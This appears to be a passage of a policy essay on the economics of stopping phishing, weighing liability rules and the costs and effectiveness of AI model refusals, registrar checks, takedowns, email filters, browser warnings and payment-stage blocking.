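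The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some people harmed by AI, but probably not fraud victims. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless, and the maker's liability isn't reduced if a third party's actions also contributed to the harm. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is normally what phishing causes.

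Someone who became ill after being defrauded might have a claim, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because it can write a delivery notice. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds an AI model released this way into a paid product can be liable for defects in the model. If a fraudster downloads the same model and runs it at home, the victim has no company to sue.

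## What each control costs for the harm it prevents

Legislatures could change most of these liability rules. In his influential book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and precautions. That usually means making the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, pay for it, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution.

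Suppose the Northway gang steals $500 from someone's card. The bank could prevent such thefts with a login check that costs $2 per theft prevented, and the host could prevent them with inspections that cost $20 per theft. The bank will spend the $2 if it has to cover the loss, but if the host has to cover it instead, the host will spend $20 to prevent the same theft, which wastes $18.

Phishing is an awkward case for this principle because the company that can act at the lowest cost may gain nothing by acting. A registrar, for example, may earn the same from a criminal's purchase as from anyone else's. Liability is meant to correct that, but a legislature first has to identify the right company. Each company knows its own costs better than the legislature does, and has a reason to argue that another company could prevent the harm for less.

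Several companies may also be able to stop the same attack. If any one of three could prevent a $300 theft by spending $120, and the law makes each pay a third of the loss, none will spend $120 to avoid paying $100. If each owes the full $300, all three may buy the precaution when one would be enough. Britain's equal split between two banks is less of a problem, since each bank still gains from any precaution that costs less than half the loss.

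Different precautions can also be cheapest for different parties. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the least-cost avoider principle when they propose requiring companies that host models to monitor for misuse and report it. They still want to rely mainly on email scanners and blocklists to stop phishing.

### The same gain at each point

A common scale helps in comparing the controls. By Moore and Clayton's estimate, removing a phishing page 24 hours after it is reported, instead of 58, prevents about 36% of its victims. Other controls would have to achieve the following to do as well:

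| Control | What would prevent 36% of victims | What could cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Removing each page at 24 hours instead of 58 | The fraudster puts up another page |
| Model refusal | 36% of campaigns never happen | Refused fraudsters use another model |
| Registrar checks | 36% of campaigns never happen | Fraudsters use another registrar, a hacked site or free hosting |
| Email filter | 36% fewer messages reach inboxes | Fraudsters send 56% more messages |
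| Browser warning | 36% of would-be victims see it in time and turn back | Fraudsters change addresses sooner |

These equivalents assume that every campaign has the same number of victims, that victims rise in proportion to delivered messages, and that attackers don't react.

The model developer has to deter 36% of campaigns, which is harder than refusing 36% of them because refused fraudsters can get their notice elsewhere. If half of them do, the developer has to refuse 72% of campaigns. If more than 64% do, even refusing every fraudster wouldn't be enough.

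To meet the target, an email filter that stops 90% of phishing would have to stop 93.6%, and one that stops 99% would have to stop 99.36%. Each further gain probably takes more work, because the messages that still get through are the hardest for the filter to recognise.

Registrars can affect only campaigns that use bought domains. If those campaigns account for three quarters of victims, in line with the share of phishing domains that are bought, registrars would have to protect 48% of those victims to reduce the total number of victims by 36%.

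The takedown figure is for one page that would otherwise last 58 hours, but real lifetimes varied widely. Combining the fitted distribution of lifetimes with the victim estimate suggests that a firm 24-hour limit would have prevented about 42% of victims, if pages removed sooner also collected 25 victims each. The limit would have affected only the pages that lasted longer than a day, a little under half of the total.

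The estimate doesn't cover removals within the first day, when the typical page now disappears. Removing a page after six hours would spare 19 of the first day's 25 victims if they arrive evenly, but none if they all arrive in the first hour. In the later data from a financial company, even removing pages as soon as they were detected would have spared only 37% of victims.

### What a prevented attack is worth

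Moore and Clayton multiplied their victim counts by $572, the research company Gartner's estimate of the average loss from identity theft, to get losses of $178 million a year from ordinary phishing against banks. Five years later, they joined Anderson, Barton and colleagues in writing a broader study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which calls the $572 "extremely suspect". Such surveys often use small samples and handle extreme answers badly. For example, if 99 people lose $100 each and one reports losing $47,300, the average is $572.

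More recently, the FBI linked the Outsider phishing kit to losses that work out to about $490 per stolen card and at most $1,900 per web address. These are rough figures for an unusually successful operation, and many malicious domains never lead to a theft.

If each phishing address causes $1,900 of harm, a removal that prevents 36% of it is worth buying for anything less than about $680. The value of checks on customers or requests also depends on how much they burden honest people. The next table assumes that a chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, that each wrong refusal costs 50 cents, and that an identity check takes $2 worth of a customer's time. It also assumes one request and one domain for each phishing address.

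| Check | Honest people affected per attack | Cost to them | Share of attacks it must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filter, if 1 request in 10,000 is for phishing | 100 | $50 | 2.6% |
| Chatbot filter, if 1 request in a million is for phishing | 10,000 | $5,000 | Impossible |
| Identity check on every domain sale, with GoDaddy's mix of customers | 20 | $40 | 2.1% |
| Identity check on bulk sales only | About 1 | $2 | 0.1% |

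If the average attack did only a tenth as much damage, each control would have to prevent ten times as large a share of attacks to be worthwhile. For the check on bulk buyers, that share would still be only about 1%, so the check could be worth the inconvenience to honest buyers even if nearly all the criminals who failed it bought their domains elsewhere.

The result for the chatbot depends on how many users want help with phishing, which only developers could estimate, and on how many fraudsters give up after a refusal. When the request is for a parcel notice, probably very few give up.

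Stricter email filtering burdens honest people very little by comparison. Microsoft says it wrongly blocks one honest message in 100,000. Doubling that rate would block ten more per million. If each mistake costs $1, the stricter filter would break even by preventing one $490 theft for every 49 million honest messages. But a lost invoice or job offer can cost far more. At $50 per mistake, the filter would have to prevent one such theft for roughly every million honest messages.

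### Four kinds of cost

None of these sums includes what the company spends running the control, or the privacy its customers lose. Prices for several controls are missing or too broad to be useful. For instance, Anderson and colleagues estimated combined sales of $500 million a year for takedown companies and sellers of bank login tools, so we can't work out the price of one removal from their figure.

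| Control | Operator's spending | Legitimate use blocked | Privacy lost | What it costs an attacker to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | No reliable figure | Honest requests refused | Little, unless the developer stores requests | Almost nothing for a simple notice; under 1 cent for a tailored email |
| Account monitoring | No reliable figure | Accounts closed by mistake | The developer keeps and reviews requests | A new account, or a model run at home |
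| Identity checks on domain buyers | No reliable figure | Delays and abandoned purchases | The registrar holds identity documents | A stolen identity, or a less strict registrar |
| Takedown | No reliable price per removal | Rare, but can disable a whole business | Little | Often $2 or less for a domain; an $88-a-week kit can supply new pages |
| Email filter | Over $1 billion a year worldwide for spam prevention, around 2010 | Honest mail in the spam folder | Software reads the mail | A fraction of a cent for another generic message |
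| Browser blocklist | No reliable figure | Honest sites lose visitors | Little with partial codes; more if the browser sends full addresses | The price of another domain |
| Bank check before a card enters a wallet | No reliable figure | A minute per customer, and some genuine cards refused | Little, because the bank already has the data | Finding another way to use the card |

Hosting can be even cheaper to replace than a domain. Anderson and colleagues cite a price of $130 to install malicious software on 1,000 computers in the United States, or 13 cents each, and as little as $3 per thousand in China. A criminal who can use such machines as relays loses very little when an internet provider disconnects one.

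Raising a fraudster's expenses by a few dollars is unlikely to stop a profitable fraud. Renting the $88 kit for a week and buying ten domains costs $108 if the domains are $2 each, and $188 if they are $10 each. One stolen card would cover the extra $80 even if the fraudster kept only a fifth of the $490. Nosyk and colleagues add that price may matter less to attackers who have plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency. A control that takes up the fraudster's time, or limits how many domains one person can buy, may therefore hinder fraud more than a higher price would.

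### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Older studies of online crime found that victims and defenders lost much more than criminals gained. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, although the cost figure covers only the United States and the revenue figure is worldwide.

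Anderson and colleagues found a similar imbalance in one case, spam. The owners of the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the spam in 2010 made about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, defenders spent over $120 for each dollar the networks' owners made.

Anderson and colleagues separate direct losses, such as stolen money and time spent resetting passwords, from indirect losses and defence costs. Defence costs include the inconvenience of missing an important email because a filter marked it as spam. For online banking, indirect losses were by far the largest. The study put the cost of securing online banking at about $1 billion a year worldwide, and the loss from people being too worried to use it at about $10 billion.

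The $10 billion estimate is little better than a guess. It starts from a survey in which 16% of people in the UK said security concerns kept them from banking online, and from an unofficial estimate that each new online customer saves a bank $70 a year. But if the figure is even roughly right, a control that makes people more confident could be worth far more than the thefts it prevents. Frequent false warnings would make people less confident.

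Anderson and colleagues conclude that society should spend less on antivirus software and other precautions and more on catching criminals. They estimate that the world spends about $400 million a year on cybercrime law enforcement and $3.4 billion on antivirus software alone. They argue that police tended to see phishing as too large and scattered to tackle, even though a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. One of them, the rock-phish gang, accounted for about half of the phishing reports in early 2007.

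The follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reaches broadly the same conclusion and adds that the authorities are especially bad at prosecuting people who run services for other criminals. Payment fraud more than doubled in value over the seven years but fell slightly as a share of all payments, so a rise in total losses doesn't necessarily mean each payment has become riskier.

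The case for more policing is stronger than the case for spending less on filters. Spammers earn little partly because filters stop most of their messages. If they would make $5 billion a year without filters, it is worth spending $1 billion to keep their earnings to a few million. Rao and Reiley note that spam would cost much more without private spending on anti-spam technology. Deciding whether to cut that spending requires an estimate of how much crime the last few million dollars prevent, which can't be found by comparing total spending with spammers' total earnings.

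### Three banks

Some frauds may be cheaper to stop at the payment stage than at the model, the registrar or the inbox. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study led by the computer scientist Stefan Savage, followed spam advertisements for medicines, fake luxury goods and software through to the sale. The researchers recorded which registrar, host and bank served each shop, and attempted 120 purchases to find out where the money went.

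The 76 authorised purchases went through 13 banks. When the researchers applied these results to all the spam they had collected, they found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. Domain sales were also fairly concentrated, with one registrar responsible for almost 40%, but a shop could replace a domain for under $1. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to get and came with setup fees. Payment companies also held back some of the shop's income in case of trouble.

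Four months later, many of the sellers had changed banks, but almost always to another bank in the original group. Only one new bank had appeared.

Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* describes a proposal to block payment for spam-advertised goods instead of pursuing the servers that send the spam. American banks would refuse certain kinds of card purchase processed by banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could update the list of those banks with a few test purchases, faster than the sellers could open new accounts. Phishers, by contrast, can usually replace a domain before anyone blocklists it.

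The refusals could be fairly narrow because merchants' banks label each shop by what it sells, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct label. Sellers would have more reason to lie about what they sell if those labels led to refusals. Nudification sites already do this with sham flower shops. The card networks fine banks for false labels, which would discourage some of the lying but probably not all.

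Payment controls also turn away honest customers. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, online merchants rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Some of those orders were certainly fraudulent, and the company behind the survey sold fraud prevention. Anderson and colleagues still thought that even a capable merchant might reject valid orders worth 2% of its sales.

The same approach should work against fake shops today, if they take cards. Blocklists caught few of them in the October test. When a shop never delivers, its customers soon complain to their banks, which can trace the complaints to one merchant account even if the shop keeps changing its domain.

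### When the thief doesn't need a merchant account

The Northway gang can use a victim's card details to buy goods from an honest shop with an ordinary merchant account, so it doesn't need the victim to pay the gang. Refusing all payments to that shop would punish the wrong business. If the gang instead takes the money through its own sham shop, it needs a merchant account, so the spam study's approach could still work.

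The trade in stolen bank logins is even harder to target. Moore and Clayton describe phishers selling the logins to specialists who emptied the accounts, sometimes through "mules", people who passed the money on for a commission. Each mule uses a personal bank account, so investigators have to find these accounts one at a time, at whichever banks the mules use, and can't cut off the whole trade by pressing three banks.

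Cryptocurrency weakens payment controls further. A victim can send it to a criminal without going through a card network or a merchant's bank. An exchange can refuse to sell the currency to the victim or to convert it to cash for the criminal, but it can't block a transfer between two private wallets.

Still, the Northway scheme has its own bottleneck, which is the bank's decision whether to let the card into the gang's wallet. If logging in to the bank's app takes a customer a minute, and that minute is worth 33 cents, the check is worthwhile if it stops at least one $490 theft for every 1,500 cards added. Banks know how often such requests turn out to be fraudulent, so they could work out whether they are above that rate.

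Controls could also target the payments criminals make to their suppliers. Nosyk and colleagues report that the registrar Porkbun accepted cryptocurrency but warned buyers that it might verify their identities, and that only a small fraction of the malicious domains in their study were registered there. The warning may have deterred phishers, or they may have preferred other registrars for other reasons. Porkbun has since moved its cryptocurrency payments to the exchange Coinbase and no longer displays the warning.

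### When two controls stop the same attack

No fraud has to get past only one control, so the value of each depends on what the others miss. If a filter stops a share *a* of fraudulent messages and a browser warning independently stops a share *b* of the rest, the share that gets through is:

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

If a filter stops 90% of 1,000 Northway notices and a browser blocks 30% of the pages, 70 notices would get past both. A bank check that independently stops half of the remaining thefts would reduce that to the equivalent of 35.

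Independent controls together prevent less harm than the sum of what each prevents alone. Two controls that each protect 36% of potential victims together protect 59%, not 72%, and three protect 74%. A control that looks worthwhile on its own may not be worth its cost once the others are in place.

Controls are rarely independent, though. If the browser's 30% covers only pages whose notices the filter already stopped, 100 notices still get through. If it includes every page whose notice the filter missed, none get through. So a company choosing a second control should test it on the attacks that got past the first. The second control's overall coverage can be very misleading, as the overlap among the four browser protections in the October test showed.

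Controls that rely on seeing the phishing page can all fail at once. A phishing kit that shows security companies an error message instead of the page can fool the email provider's scanner, the blocklist operator and the host's complaints desk, and adding a second scanner of the same kind won't help much. A bank can still see an unfamiliar phone trying to add a card, because that evidence doesn't depend on the page.

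Some attacks are designed to continue unless several controls succeed at once. The rock-phish gang's domains, for instance, could switch to any machine that was still working. If a domain can use any of five machines, and defenders have an even chance of removing each one, the domain survives 97% of the time, so disconnecting half of the machines does little on its own.

Internet providers and registrars might have done better if they had worked from the same list and acted on the same day. Moore and Clayton suggest that banks weren't making a convincing case to both groups, or didn't fully understand how the gang used its domains and machines.

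Sharing reports should be one of the cheaper improvements, because one confirmed address can go to the filter, the browser, the host, the registrar and the bank. But sharing also makes those controls depend on the same discovery. If nobody reports the Northway page for nine hours, all of them may fail to protect its first victims unless one of them can detect the fraud from its own evidence.
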